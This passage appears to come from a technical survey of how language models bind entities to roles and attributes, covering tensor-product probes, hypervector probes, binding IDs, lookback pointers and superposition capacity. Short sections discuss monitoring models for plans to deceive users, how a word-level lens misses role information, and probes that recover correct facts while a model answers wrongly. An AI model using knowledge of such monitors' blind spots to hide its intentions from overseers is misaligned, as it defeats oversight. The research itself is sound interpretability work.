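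One control experiment shows that accuracy is weak evidence even for a compressed probe. Lee and colleagues replaced OthelloGPT's hidden vectors with sums of random vectors, using a different random vector for each square–colour pair. These codes have no common rule for binding, yet a probe trained on them also reached 99 percent accuracy. A probe may tolerate considerable distortion because it only has to give the right colour the highest of three scores.

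The learned square vectors are more informative. About 60 percent of their nearest neighbours were also neighbours on the board. Row and column distances between squares explained 54 percent of the variance in the cosines between their vectors, compared with 24 percent for the random codes and 3 percent when the training boards had random colours. Some of the geometry therefore comes from OthelloGPT itself. Lee's team does not claim that the model computes tensor products or stores the board in that form.

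They also used the probe to edit the board. To change the colour of square s, they computed

ΔB = r_s ⊗ (f_new − f_old)

and used the pseudo-inverse of M, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that has none, to turn this into a change in h. In tests on 1,000 positions, OthelloGPT then predicted almost exactly the moves that would be legal on the edited board, even after several simultaneous edits. The team tried a range of edit strengths on each position, which made success easier. Adding the ordinary linear directions worked about as well, so the edits confirm that OthelloGPT uses these directions but don't favour the tensor-product description of them.

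### Four methods from one fit

Zhang and McCoy asked whether a tensor-product formula could explain why several common ways of studying language models work. They fitted the formula to short sentences that combined 77 occupations with five verbs. The formula explained 90 to 94 percent of the variance for the embedding models, which produce sentence vectors, and 64 to 74 percent for the language models.

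The vector analogy is the simplest case because, in the formula h = W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b, replacing "doctor" with "lawyer" as the subject adds the same vector, W((f_lawyer − f_doctor) ⊗ r_subject), to h whatever the rest of the sentence. In ModernBERT, an embedding model, differences from analogous pairs of sentences had an average cosine of 0.89 with one another and 0.94 with the formula's prediction. Zhang and McCoy also added predicted differences to real vectors and searched all 29,645 possible sentences for the nearest match. This found the right sentence at least as often as the usual method, which takes the difference from two other sentences.

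A linear probe also follows from the formula, in three steps:

1. Subtract b from h and multiply by the pseudo-inverse W⁺. This gives an estimate T̂ of the tensor-product table.
2. Multiply T̂ by the unbinding vector u_j for the role in question, such as "subject". This gives an estimate of the filler.
3. Take the dot product of that estimate with every known filler vector.

The score for filler f in role j is therefore f · (T̂ u_j). Every step is linear apart from subtracting a constant, so the steps together form a linear probe that needs no training of its own. The probes for subject and object use the same filler vectors and differ only in u_j.

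Surprisingly, the first step works even though W usually discards most of the table. In the recurrent networks that Zhang and McCoy studied, W reduces 4,096 numbers to 256 or 512, depending on the type of network. They found that a suitably damped pseudo-inverse was enough, but had no principled explanation. It may work partly because the inputs use so little of the table. With 20 symbols in six positions, the tables can vary in at most 6 × 19 = 114 independent ways, which even 256 numbers are enough to capture.

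The table compares the accuracy of these constructed probes with that of trained ones. The GRU and LSTM are recurrent networks that learned to reverse sequences.

| Model and item | Trained probe | Constructed probe |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, subject | 99.3% | 89.6% |
| ModernBERT, object | 96.5% | 91.5% |
| EmbeddingGemma, subject | 99.8% | 100% |
| GRU, first symbol | 58.7% | 57.3% |
| LSTM, first symbol | 65.9% | 75.6% |

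In the last row, both probes are linear but the constructed one does better, so training can't have found the best linear probe. Low accuracy also doesn't mean the information is missing. When the GRU's own decoder received the formula's vectors, it reversed more than 99.9 percent of the sequences correctly.

The third method is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a hidden vector as a sum of a few features from a long list. Zhang and McCoy made one feature for each role–filler pair, with a strength of f · (T̂ u_j), or zero if that is negative. The 159 features reconstructed 96 percent of the variance on average. For the language models they reconstructed 98 to 99 percent, while the formula itself explained only 64 to 74 percent. The features can do better because their strengths can vary from sentence to sentence, whereas the formula adds a fixed vector for each pair. Good reconstruction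 is therefore poor evidence that the model's vectors are sums of fixed contributions.

The fourth is activation patching, which replaces a vector with one copied from a sentence with a different subject. This should change the vector by the same difference as in the analogy, which explains why copied vectors and formula edits had nearly identical effects.

All four derivations would also work if a model had an unrelated vector for each role–filler pair, since they depend mainly on adding the pairs' vectors. The fits can't rule out such a lookup table, because the filler vectors have 128 or 256 components for only 82 words, which is enough room to store one. Zhang and McCoy therefore withheld some pairs. In the recurrent networks, they left out one symbol at each position and tested the formula on sequences that contained at least one of the missing pairs. The decoders got 82 to 100 percent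 of these right, which a lookup table could not have achieved.

For the embedding models, they withheld seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects. The formula explained 95 percent of the variance in sentences with a withheld noun-role pair, compared with 97 percent in other new sentences. This is weaker evidence of binding, because if a noun contributes nearly the same vector in both roles, the formula could predict most of the missing contribution without capturing what distinguishes subject from object.

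### Training a network to output hypervectors

Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, translated hidden vectors into a VSA that they had designed. They gave language models unfinished analogies such as "Denmark:krone=Mexico:", where the right answer is "peso". Each concept has a random hypervector of 4,096 signs, and the target for this example is

y = Denmark ∘ krone + Mexico ∘ peso

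with the sum reduced to signs. Binding is component-wise multiplication, so multiplying y by "Mexico" gives "peso" plus noise.

To build the probe's input, Bronzini's team took the vectors for the prompt's last token from the upper half of the model's layers, grouped them into five clusters and added up the cluster averages. They then trained a neural network with 55 to 71 million weights to map this sum to y. They did this for six language models, from GPT-2-medium to Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters.

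On average, the trained networks predicted 93 percent of the signs correctly, and their outputs had a cosine of 0.88 with the targets. With scrambled inputs, accuracy fell to 75 percent and the cosine to 0.5. Always guessing −1 would get exactly these scores if three quarters of the signs were negative. That happens if every tie in the sum becomes −1, because two random signs cancel half the time and are both negative a quarter of the time. Reading the language model therefore raises accuracy from 75 to 93 percent.

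To decode an output, Bronzini and colleagues unbound it with various concepts from the prompt and accepted any codebook entry with a cosine above 0.1. With 4,096 components, this threshold is more than six standard deviations above chance, so false matches are unlikely. They tested the probe on prompts worded differently, such as "Croatia is to Croatian as Switzerland is to". The probe's best match was the right answer 83 percent of the time, averaged over the six models. With scrambled inputs the figure fell to 8 percent, and unbinding with unrelated concepts gave 10 percent.

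Two other methods found the answers less often. Translating hidden vectors directly into next-word scores produced none of the relevant concepts in nearly 30 percent of cases. Sparse autoencoders had the answer among their ten strongest features 46 percent of the time, but they were trained without labels.

The probe often recovered the right answer when the language model failed to predict it. Llama 4 ranked the right answer as the most likely next token only 8 percent of the time, often because it predicted a space first. In about half of the cases, the answer wasn't even among its top five predictions, but the probe recovered both the answer and its partner in 70 percent of those cases. Bronzini's team concludes that the model's internal state often contains an answer that the model doesn't output.

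The probe may instead be supplying the answer. Its training target always contained "peso" after "Denmark:krone=Mexico:", whether or not the language model had learned Mexico's currency. A network with tens of millions of weights could learn to recognise "Mexico" and "currency" in the hidden vector and output the remembered product Mexico ∘ peso. New wording doesn't rule this out if the same pairs occur in training, and neither do the scrambled inputs. But the probe doesn't always return a remembered answer. It found no concepts in about 90 percent of problems such as "80 is to 160 as 98 is to".

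The experiment also provides no evidence that language models bind by multiplication. The designers chose the random codebook and the binding operation, and a large enough network could learn many other output codes equally well. Withholding pairs from training would be a harsh test, because networks trained to output such products have trouble with new combinations, as the puzzle solver by Hersche and colleagues did. Bronzini and colleagues acknowledge that their probe translates in only one direction, so they can't use it to edit a hidden vector and check the effect on the model.

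In a second experiment, they trained probes to list the concepts in questions about Wikipedia articles. The targets were plain sums, such as name + ship + Napoleon, so this test involves no roles. For Llama 3.1, the outputs had a cosine similarity of 0.53 with the targets, compared with 0.24 when the inputs were scrambled. After Llama answered, the concepts in its hidden vector were less similar to the question than before, by 4.8 percent over all answers and 8 percent over wrong ones. The team suggests that the model loses track of the question, but the correlation between answer quality and question-related concepts was only 0.2.

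### Roles outside the words a model can report

The probes above read a model's whole hidden vector. In 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues described a way to read a small part of it as words. Their J-lens gives every word in the vocabulary a direction in the residual stream, chosen so that moving along it makes the model more likely to output that word. A few of these directions, added with positive weights, approximate part of the hidden vector. This part accounts for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance but strongly influences which concepts the model uses.

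Some researchers hope to monitor models by reading these words before the model answers, but "the model plans to deceive the user" and "the user plans to deceive the model" could produce the same list. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the part of the vector that the lens selects also contains roles. Earlier work on propositional probes had looked for binding in the full stream.

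One study used 2,400 sentences about three pairs of people, such as a doctor and a nurse. The sentences varied who acted on whom, who was mentioned first, and the grammatical construction, so that word order alone didn't reveal the roles. The study trained linear probes to determine from the sentence's last token whether a given person was the agent, the one who acts. The word-related part consisted of up to 16 lens directions. The table shows the probes' accuracy, where guessing gives 50 percent.

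| Read from | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Stream without the word-related part | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace with 16 dimensions | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| Word-related part | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The word-related part did slightly worse than a random subspace of the same size. The comparison isn't perfect, because the lens selects different words for each sentence while the random subspace stays fixed. But removing the word-related part hardly affected the probe, so most of the role information must lie outside it.

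A linear probe could miss roles stored as products, since reading a role without knowing its filler may require multiplying components. Dawlah and colleagues therefore also tried probes that use such products and probes with other nonlinear features. The random subspace still did better than the word-related part, and changing the strength of the penalty on the probe's weights didn't change this.

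Even in the whole stream, the probes transferred poorly to new people. When the team trained them on two pairs and tested them on the third, using the vector at the person's own token, accuracy was 59 to 64 percent, and 51 to 52 percent for the word-related part. At the last token, every source scored below chance, which the team attributes to the probing set-up. Poor transfer is compatible with a tensor product. Moving a filler f from patient to agent changes the table by f ⊗ (r_agent − r_patient), so the direction that indicates the role of "doctor" can differ from the one for "driver". Unrelated codes for each pair would also transfer poorly, so this test can't distinguish them from a tensor product.

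Dawlah's team also tried to change the roles. They averaged the gradient of the difference between the two people's name scores and pushed the hidden vector along that average. In Gemma-3-12B, this shifted the log-odds of naming one person as the agent by about one unit in either direction, while a random push had almost no effect. But if the push changed the binding, its effect should depend on the role the person already has in the sentence. It showed no more of this dependence than a push designed for a person who wasn't mentioned. The gradient is close to the difference between the two names' lens directions, so the push may favour one name whatever its role.

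This negative result is less secure than the probe results. To check their editing method, the team used the lens to swap one person for another, such as "doctor" for "nurse". The swap changed the relevant probability by less than half a percentage point in all three models, when they had required five points, so their edits may have been too weak to affect binding.

The last test removed the ten most active word directions at a person's token. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, accuracy on questions about who did what fell from 99 to 74 percent. The model still identified the person who matched a professional description 92 percent of the time, and removing a random subspace had almost no effect. Accuracy also fell with all three versions of the lens, but not when the team removed the directions at the last token instead. So in this model, binding depends on something in the word-related part, even though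 probes can barely read roles from it.

Dawlah and colleagues count this model as an exception because they found no damage specific to binding in the other two. In Qwen3.6-27B, the same removal lowered accuracy only from 79 to 77 percent. The result for Gemma-3-12B is less clear. Accuracy fell from 88 to 74 percent, and the loss specific to binding was almost as large as in the bigger Gemma model. The team set this result aside because the two kinds of question weren't equally difficult for the model and removing the directions also hurt its answers about professions. The larger Gemma is also the only instruction-tuned model of the three, so the tests can't separate the effects of instruction tuning and size.

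## How language models link entities to their attributes in context

A probe on a sentence's last token can find only the roles stored in that token's vector. But a transformer also keeps the vectors of all earlier tokens, so it may be able to link two words without putting the pair into a single vector. To answer "Ann" to the prompt "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a language model has to link each person (the entity) to a food (the attribute). These links hold only in this text, so they can't be in the model's weights and must be somewhere in the vectors for the prompt.

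### Matching tags

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models mark the two members of a pair with matching tags, which they call binding IDs. In their account, each word's vector is the sum of a vector for the word and a tag for the pair:

| | Entity | Attribute |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | Pete + e₁ | jam + a₁ |
| Second pair | Ann + e₂ | pie + a₂ |

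The tags don't depend on the words. The vectors e₁ and a₁ can be quite different, as long as the model can match them.

Most of the tests used LLaMA-30b and short texts about two people who each live in the capital of some country. The questions named a person and asked for the place, much as "What does Ann love?" names a person and asks for a food. In one test, the researchers replaced the vectors of a single word with those of a word from another prompt and kept the vectors for the rest of the text fixed. If "ale" is the first food in the other prompt, copying its vectors over those of "jam" should make the model answer that Pete loves ale and that Ann still loves pie. The equivalent edits in the test had this effect.

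Feng and Steinhardt isolated the tags by subtracting the first entity's average vector from the second's, using 500 samples. The words average out, which leaves e₂ − e₁. Adding this difference to Pete's vector and subtracting it from Ann's should swap their foods. The table shows how often the model's answers still agreed with the original text.

| Edit | Questions about the first entity | Questions about the second entity |
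|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the entities' tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap the attributes' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Random vectors of the same lengths, added to both | 97% | 100% |

With only two candidate answers, a score near zero means the pairs have switched. Swapping both sets of tags restores the original pairs, as the account predicts.

The tags that link entities to their attributes aren't simply token positions. Rotary encodings apply position inside the attention computation, so researchers can change a token's apparent position without changing its vector. Swapping the apparent positions of the two entities had almost no effect on the answers. Moving an attribute later in the text raised its score slightly, whichever entity the question was about.

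Tags also carried over from one task to another. In texts with three pairs, where guessing gives 33 percent, accuracy was 88 percent with the task's own tags, 80 percent with tags from sentences about favourite fruits and 71 percent with tags from sentences about coloured shapes. The method worked in all sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA models and was more reliable in larger ones. Weighted sums of tags also worked as tags, but when two pairs had nearly the same tag, the model confused them.

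One exception was a task whose prompts listed answer options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive". A fine-tuned model stored the letter itself at the end of the option's text, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding. Copying the vectors of the last two tokens from a prompt with the letters exchanged switched nearly all the answers, even though those tokens were identical in both prompts.

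### Added tags and multiplied tags

Unlike a bound pair in a VSA, Ann + e₂ is only a superposition. The difference matters as soon as several words share a vector. Adding up the two people's vectors gives

(Pete + e₁) + (Ann + e₂) = (Pete + e₂) + (Ann + e₁)

and the sum no longer shows which tag belongs to whom. With multiplied tags, Pete ∘ e₁ + Ann ∘ e₂ and Pete ∘ e₂ + Ann ∘ e₁ are different vectors. Added tags therefore solve the binding problem only while the words stay in separate vectors, which a transformer's tokens provide.

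Multiplication does come in when the model compares tags. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, assumed that some matrix H makes the number

eᵢᵀ H aⱼ

high when i = j and low otherwise. This expression is bilinear, meaning linear in each of the two tags. For example, let e₁ = (1, 0), e₂ = (0, 1), a₁ = (1, 1) and a₂ = (1, −1). Plain dot products don't match these tags, because e₁ scores 1 with both a₁ and a₂. But if H has the rows (½, ½) and (½, −½), it turns a₁ into (1, 0) and a₂ into (0, 1), so each entity scores 1 with its own attribute and 0 with the other. The score is the dot product of H with the outer product eᵢ ⊗ aⱼ. An attention score has the same bilinear form, and Feng and Steinhardt speculate that some attention heads compare tags.

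To find H, the researchers first erased the pairing by moving both entity tags to their midpoint and both attribute tags to theirs, which reduced the model to chance accuracy. They then considered adding a small vector x to Pete's tag and subtracting it from Ann's, and adding a small vector y to jam's tag and subtracting it from pie's. If x and y match under H, this restores the original pairing, and the average probability F(x, y) of a correct answer rises above one half. Differentiating F once with respect to x and once with respect to y gives H up to a scale factor.

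In Tulu-2-13b, whose vectors have 5,120 components, the 50 strongest directions of H were enough to encode which attribute belonged to which person. Swapping only the parts of two people's vectors that lie along these directions made the model swap their attributes. This also worked for a third person, although H came from texts about only two people.

### Propositional probes

The resulting probe turns a text into a list of statements such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse). Simple classifiers find the names, countries, foods and occupations at individual tokens, and a score based on H pairs each attribute with a name. Feng and colleagues trained the classifiers only on template sentences, then tested the probe on short stories and their Spanish translations. The results below are the number of correct statements divided by the number of distinct statements that appear in either the probe's list or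 the true list.

| Text | Asking the model | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates, after "Always answer the opposite" | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Spanish, after training the model to answer wrongly | 0.00 | 0.68 |

Replacing H with a random 50-dimensional subspace lowered the score on templates to 0.33, so the probe depends on the pairing and not just on finding the right words. The last two rows suggest that a model can keep the correct pairs while giving wrong answers about them. However, the probe got the whole list right for only 55 percent of the stories, and with three people its score didn't clearly separate the second from the third.

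### Order tags and lookbacks

The tags seem to encode mainly the order in which the pairs appear. "Ann" and "pie" would both be tagged as "second pair", wherever that pair is in the text. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Large Language Models* (2024) located this order information in a small subspace and found that shifting an entity's vector along one direction changed which attribute the model gave it.

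When each person has several attributes, identifying an attribute takes two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation. In "Pete loves jam and hates ale, Ann loves pie and hates tea", the word "tea" belongs to the second person and the second relation. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) found both numbers in the attribute vectors of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. A linear map with two to five components recovers them almost perfectly, and plotting the vectors along the two main directions gives a rough grid, with one cell for each combination of person and relation.

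They then moved an attribute's vector across this plane. The model scored the attribute highest when its vector was in the cell for the person and relation in question. Pushing vectors out of their cells sharply lowered accuracy, while pushing them in random directions had little effect.

Relations with similar meanings have similar coordinates, so the coordinates don't depend only on order. A grid like this suggests that the model adds a tag for the person and a tag for the relation, but the grid could also be the linear part of a more complicated code. Dai and colleagues used artificial texts, and in real documents they found the pattern only where the text resembled the training examples.

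A tag is useful only if the model can look it up later. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) describes one account of this lookup, which Nikhil Prakash and colleagues call a "lookback". When the model reads "Ann loves pie", it gathers information about the whole clause at the last word, including an address. When it later reads a question about the clause, it produces a pointer that matches this address. Attention uses the match to find the token and copy the needed information from it. The pointer is in the query, the address in the key and the content in the value. Most researchers had assumed that the address was the clause's position among the other clauses.

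### Three ways to find Ann

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this assumption on lists of up to 20 clauses and found that models combine three kinds of pointer. For "Who loves pie?", they work as follows:

- Positional: "pie" is in the second clause, so return the person in the second clause.
- Lexical: return the person from the clause that contains "pie".
- Reflexive: follow a pointer to "Ann" itself.

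The reflexive pointer is useful because attention only runs from later words to earlier ones, though the pointer seems redundant, since having a pointer to "Ann" already amounts to knowing the answer. The vector for "Ann" can't contain the later word "pie", so a query about pie can't match it. The model can instead store a pointer to "Ann" in the vector for "pie", retrieve it when the question mentions pie, and follow it back to "Ann". "What does Ann love?" doesn't have this problem, because the vector for "pie" can contain "Ann".

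In an ordinary prompt, all three pointers lead to the same answer. To separate them, the researchers ran the model on a second prompt and copied the vector of its last token into the original run, just before the layers where the model retrieves the answer. Here is their design adapted to the example:

- Original: "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie, Joe loves ale, Tim loves tea. Who loves tea?"
- Second prompt: "Joe loves pie, Pete loves ale, Ann loves jam, Tim loves tea. Who loves pie?"

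| What the copied vector specifies | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|
| The first clause | Pete |
| The clause with "pie" | Ann |
| The token "Joe" | Joe |
| Nothing about the answer | Tim |

The team tested nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks, and tested two of these models on all ten tasks.

In lists of 20 clauses, the positional pointer almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 percent of the answers. Many other answers named someone from a nearby clause, so the model still encoded the approximate position. A VSA makes the same kind of error when neighbouring values have similar vectors.

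The other two pointers, lexical and reflexive, are much sharper, and how much the model relies on each depends on where the answer appears in its clause. In three-item clauses, the reflexive pointer was the main backup when the answer came first, as with "Who loves pie?". The lexical pointer was the main backup when the answer came last, and both contributed when it was in the middle.

The copied vector might have contained the answer "Joe" itself instead of a pointer to it. To check, the team used second prompts whose answer didn't occur in the original text. Copying the vector at the usual layer did not make the model give this answer, because the original text didn't contain the word the pointer referred to. Copying it one layer later did, because by then the model had retrieved the word.

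### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the pointers in a formula that gives each clause i a score:

score(i) = w_P · N(i; p, σ²) + w_L · [i = l] + w_R · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers point to. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ depends on p. Square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w_L and w_R can differ from clause to clause.

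For Gemma-2-2b on a music task, the researchers ran all 20³ = 8,000 combinations of p, l and r and averaged the model's predictions over 150 edits for each. They fitted the formula to 70 percent of the combinations and tested it on another 15 percent. The table compares the formula's probabilities with the model's, using a measure that ranges from 0 for distributions with no overlap to 1 for identical ones.

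| Formula | Answer first in its clause | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pointers | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the positional pointer | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical pointer | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive pointer | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Positional pointer only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional pointer only, exact clause | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
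| Equal probability for every clause | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The paper's figure of 95 percent agreement comes from an average similarity of 0.95 between the two sets of probabilities. It doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95 percent of individual answers. Averaging over 150 edits also removes variation that the formula would otherwise have to explain. The paper contrasts 0.95 with 0.44 for the older view that models use position alone, but much of that gap comes from requiring the position to be exact, since a blurred position alone averages about 0.76. The lexical and reflexive pointers account for the remaining rise to 0.95, which is still a large improvement.

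The mixture also changes with text length. When the team put filler sentences between the clauses, the lexical pointer weakened and the positional one became blurrier. With 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information had almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first clause. The team suggests this may help explain why language models often miss facts in the middle of long texts.

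### How training produces tags and pointers

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall". They then swapped the tags of the two pairs and measured how often the answer switched. It switched 23 percent of the time with a vocabulary of five words and nearly always with larger vocabularies. When each word appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute, the rate fell from 100 to 44 percent.

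Varied training data seems to matter because it makes shortcuts less useful. In a related task, networks had to infer from one example whether a sequence followed the pattern ABA or ABB. Networks trained with 50 or 100 different words learned to solve it, but swapping their internal codes for A and B almost never had the expected effect, and did so only when training continued long after accuracy levelled off.

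Attention wasn't necessary for this result. A plain feed-forward network, which receives all the words side by side in one long vector, also switched its answer 100 percent of the time when Li and Webb exchanged the tags. They conclude that data diversity matters more than architecture. This is good evidence for small networks and two pairs, but a network with a fixed place for every word can't process a text of arbitrary length. In such short sequences, the tag may also do little more than encode the word's position.

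*Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) traces how a two-layer transformer learns to solve problems such as "c = 1, b = 17, b + 19", with sums taken modulo 59. The network learned addition first and variables later. After training, its first layer copies each variable's name to the number that follows it, so the vector for 17 also contains "b". The second layer retrieves 17 by matching the "b" in the question with this copy, so the name serves as a lexical pointer. The network then adds the retrieved vectors for 17 and 19 into one vector, from which the feed-forward layer computes the answer. The two numbers need no roles because their order doesn't affect the sum. The network was also right 99.6 percent of the time when variables appeared on a side of the plus sign where they had never occurred in training.

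Training on images can replace positional pointers with lexical ones. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer to find a shape's label from its colour in lists of up to eight labelled shapes. It learned the task perfectly but relied almost entirely on position, and its accuracy on longer lists averaged 37.2 percent. They then trained it on pictures of the shapes, followed by a mixture of pictures and text. Although training still never included more than eight shapes at once, accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5 percent.

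They argue that a shape can appear anywhere in a picture, so its position gives no clue to the answer and the network has to match content. Tests with copied vectors, following the method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, confirmed that the image-trained network relied mostly on content, even for text. Pictures also take up many tokens, which might have taught the network to handle longer inputs. Spreading out the text with meaningless tokens raised accuracy only to 57.5 percent, while using both methods raised it to 83.6 percent.

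Large models show a similar but smaller shift. Buzeta and colleagues compared the strength of lexical and positional pointers in three generations of Qwen models with and without vision.

| Model | Lexical-to-positional ratio, text only | With vision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.22 | 1.28 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.82 | 2.46 |

The models with vision also did better at finding facts in long texts. This comparison is less conclusive than the small experiment, because the released models may differ in other parts of their training.

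The attention heads involved may also vary from model to model. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, disabled groups of heads in three models with about a billion active parameters and tested the models on four tasks, including linking names to cities. Any two combinations of model and task differed either in the kind of head they depended on most or in how strongly they depended on it. Similar tags in two models therefore don't imply that the same kinds of heads process them.

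### Are pointers a form of VSA binding?

Tags serve many of the same functions as VSA roles. The same tag can go with any word, and swapping two tags changes the pairs in the same way whatever the words are, which is the kind of systematic behaviour Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted from a symbol system. Token vectors are also superpositions. The vector for "pie" can contain the word, its tag and information about "Ann", and later layers can read these separately. The match between a pointer and an address also depends on products of their components, as unbinding does.

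Despite these similarities, the mechanism differs from VSA binding. In the tag account, "Ann" and "pie" stay in separate tokens and never form a single vector. Even where a model copies "Ann" into the vector for "pie", a plain sum is enough, because the other pairs are in other tokens. The model finds the right token by its address and copies the content, much as a computer reads from memory. Separate tokens also avoid the crosstalk of a VSA sum, although attention can still pick the wrong address, which would explain errors where the model answers from a neighbouring clause.

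A VSA record of the whole text would also put all the pairs into one vector. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that probes of Llama-3.1-70B, run on texts about the changing contents of seven boxes, didn't find the overall state of the boxes in the final token's vector. If that vector held a VSA record with fixed roles and fillers, a trained probe should have been able to learn to unbind it, because unbinding would be a linear operation.

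Pointers therefore describe how models retrieve entities from lists like these better than VSA binding does. Models could still use products elsewhere. McCoy and colleagues recovered whole sentences from the vector at the full stop, which added tags alone can't explain. A model could keep such a summary and still answer questions by going back to the separate tokens. Blocking attention to every text token except the full stop would show whether the summary alone is enough to answer "Who loves pie?"

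## Engineered and learned superposition compared

Even a transformer that keeps its pairs in separate tokens has to store several features in each token's vector. The capacity law for VSA sums gives a rough estimate of how many features one vector can hold.

Suppose a model's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and the model has 100,000 possible features, each with a random direction. Only some are active at a time, all with equal strength. For a 1 percent error rate, the simple formula of Frady and colleagues requires s² = 4 × (ln 99,999 − ln 0.02) = 61.7, which allows 4,096/61.7, or about 66 active features. Their tighter formula allows 77, and the full integral about 88.

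These figures are for choosing one symbol at a known position. A token's features have no positions, so a reader has to decide whether each of the 100,000 features is present. With 72 active features and a threshold of 0.69, the readout misses each active feature 1 percent of the time and has a 1 percent chance of reporting at least one absent feature. Accepting an average of one false report per vector allows 94 active features.

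A model can have many more features in total than can be active at once, and the total hardly affects how many can be active. With 8 million possible features, the simple formula still allows 52 active ones.

| | VSA | Trained transformer | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions | random | learned | small on average |
| Items | independent | often related | lower for similar features |
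| Strengths | equal | varying | higher for strong features, lower for weak ones |
| Readout | comparison with a codebook | nonlinear layers | uncertain |
| Storage | one vector | one vector per token | much higher for a whole text |

### What training can and can't improve

One might expect training to find directions that overlap much less than random ones, but geometry leaves little room for this. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, cite a lower bound on the largest cosine among D vectors in N dimensions:

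√((D − N) / (N(D − 1)))

For 100,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the Welch bound is 0.0153, and neither the largest absolute cosine between pairs nor the root-mean-square cosine can be lower. Two random vectors typically have a cosine of 0.0156, so training can barely reduce the root-mean-square overlap below that of random vectors. But it can choose which features overlap, and overlap does little harm between features that never occur together.

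Liu and colleagues also trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists of features. When the networks represented many more features than they had dimensions, both the squared overlaps and the reconstruction error fell in inverse proportion to the width. Four families of open language models matched these predictions. The features measured in the language models were the tokens in their output layers, so the result supports the assumed size of the crosstalk but doesn't show how many concepts a middle layer can hold at once.

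Training also gives related features similar directions. Knittel and colleagues note that in GPT-2, the vectors for different versions of the token "the" have high dot products. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such alignment is useful because it encodes relations and lets features share information. The alignment also produces crosstalk that extra dimensions don't remove.

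A separate probe vector for each feature can reduce this crosstalk. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that features with highly similar directions can still be read if each direction is nearly perpendicular to the other features' probe vectors. These probe vectors serve the same purpose as the unbinding vectors of a tensor product, and they likewise amplify other noise when features are very similar.

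Unequal feature strengths can change the estimate more than any of this. A feature half as strong as the others is readable only when at most about 17 features are active, instead of 66. Content that isn't part of any known feature also counts as noise. If it made up 30 percent of the vector's squared length, the limit would fall from 66 to 46.

### Linear probes and nonlinear layers

The estimate applies to typical combinations of features. For random vectors of this size, the bound of Thomas and colleagues guarantees correct readings of every combination only when at most four features are active. Garg and colleagues show that even with better vectors, the width must grow almost as fast as k² for linear probes to read every combination of k active features, and adding a threshold to each probe barely helps. A decoder that solves for all the features together, such as LASSO, needs a width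 on the order of only k ln(D/k).

Nonlinear readout helps more when features rarely occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses the case of two features in one dimension. Suppose the stored number h is one feature's value minus the other's, and neither value is ever negative. If at most one feature is active, taking h and −h and replacing whichever is negative with zero recovers both features. The best linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained.

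But a transformer layer also has to compute new features, not just restore stored ones. Shi and colleagues describe Adler and Shavit's result that, for certain families of logical tasks, a network needs more width to compute the answers than to store them. A layer may therefore be able to use fewer features than it can hold.

Whatever the right number is, it applies to each token separately, and a text of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 such vectors at every layer.

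### One concept, several dictionary entries

Researchers often look for a model's features with sparse autoencoders, which produce lists of features called dictionaries. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) warned in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* that binding could make these dictionaries misleading.

For example, let "cats" be (1, 0, 0, 0) and "dogs" be (0, 1, 0, 0). A network leaves the subject's vector unchanged, multiplies the object's vector by a matrix A that moves the first two components into the last two places, and adds the results. "Cats chase dogs" is then (1, 0, 0, 1), and "dogs chase cats" is (0, 1, 1, 0).

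| Dictionary entry | Vector | Active in "cats chase dogs" | Active in "dogs chase cats" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats | (1, 0, 0, 0) | yes | no |
| dogs | (0, 1, 0, 0) | no | yes |
| A × cats | (0, 0, 1, 0) | no | yes |
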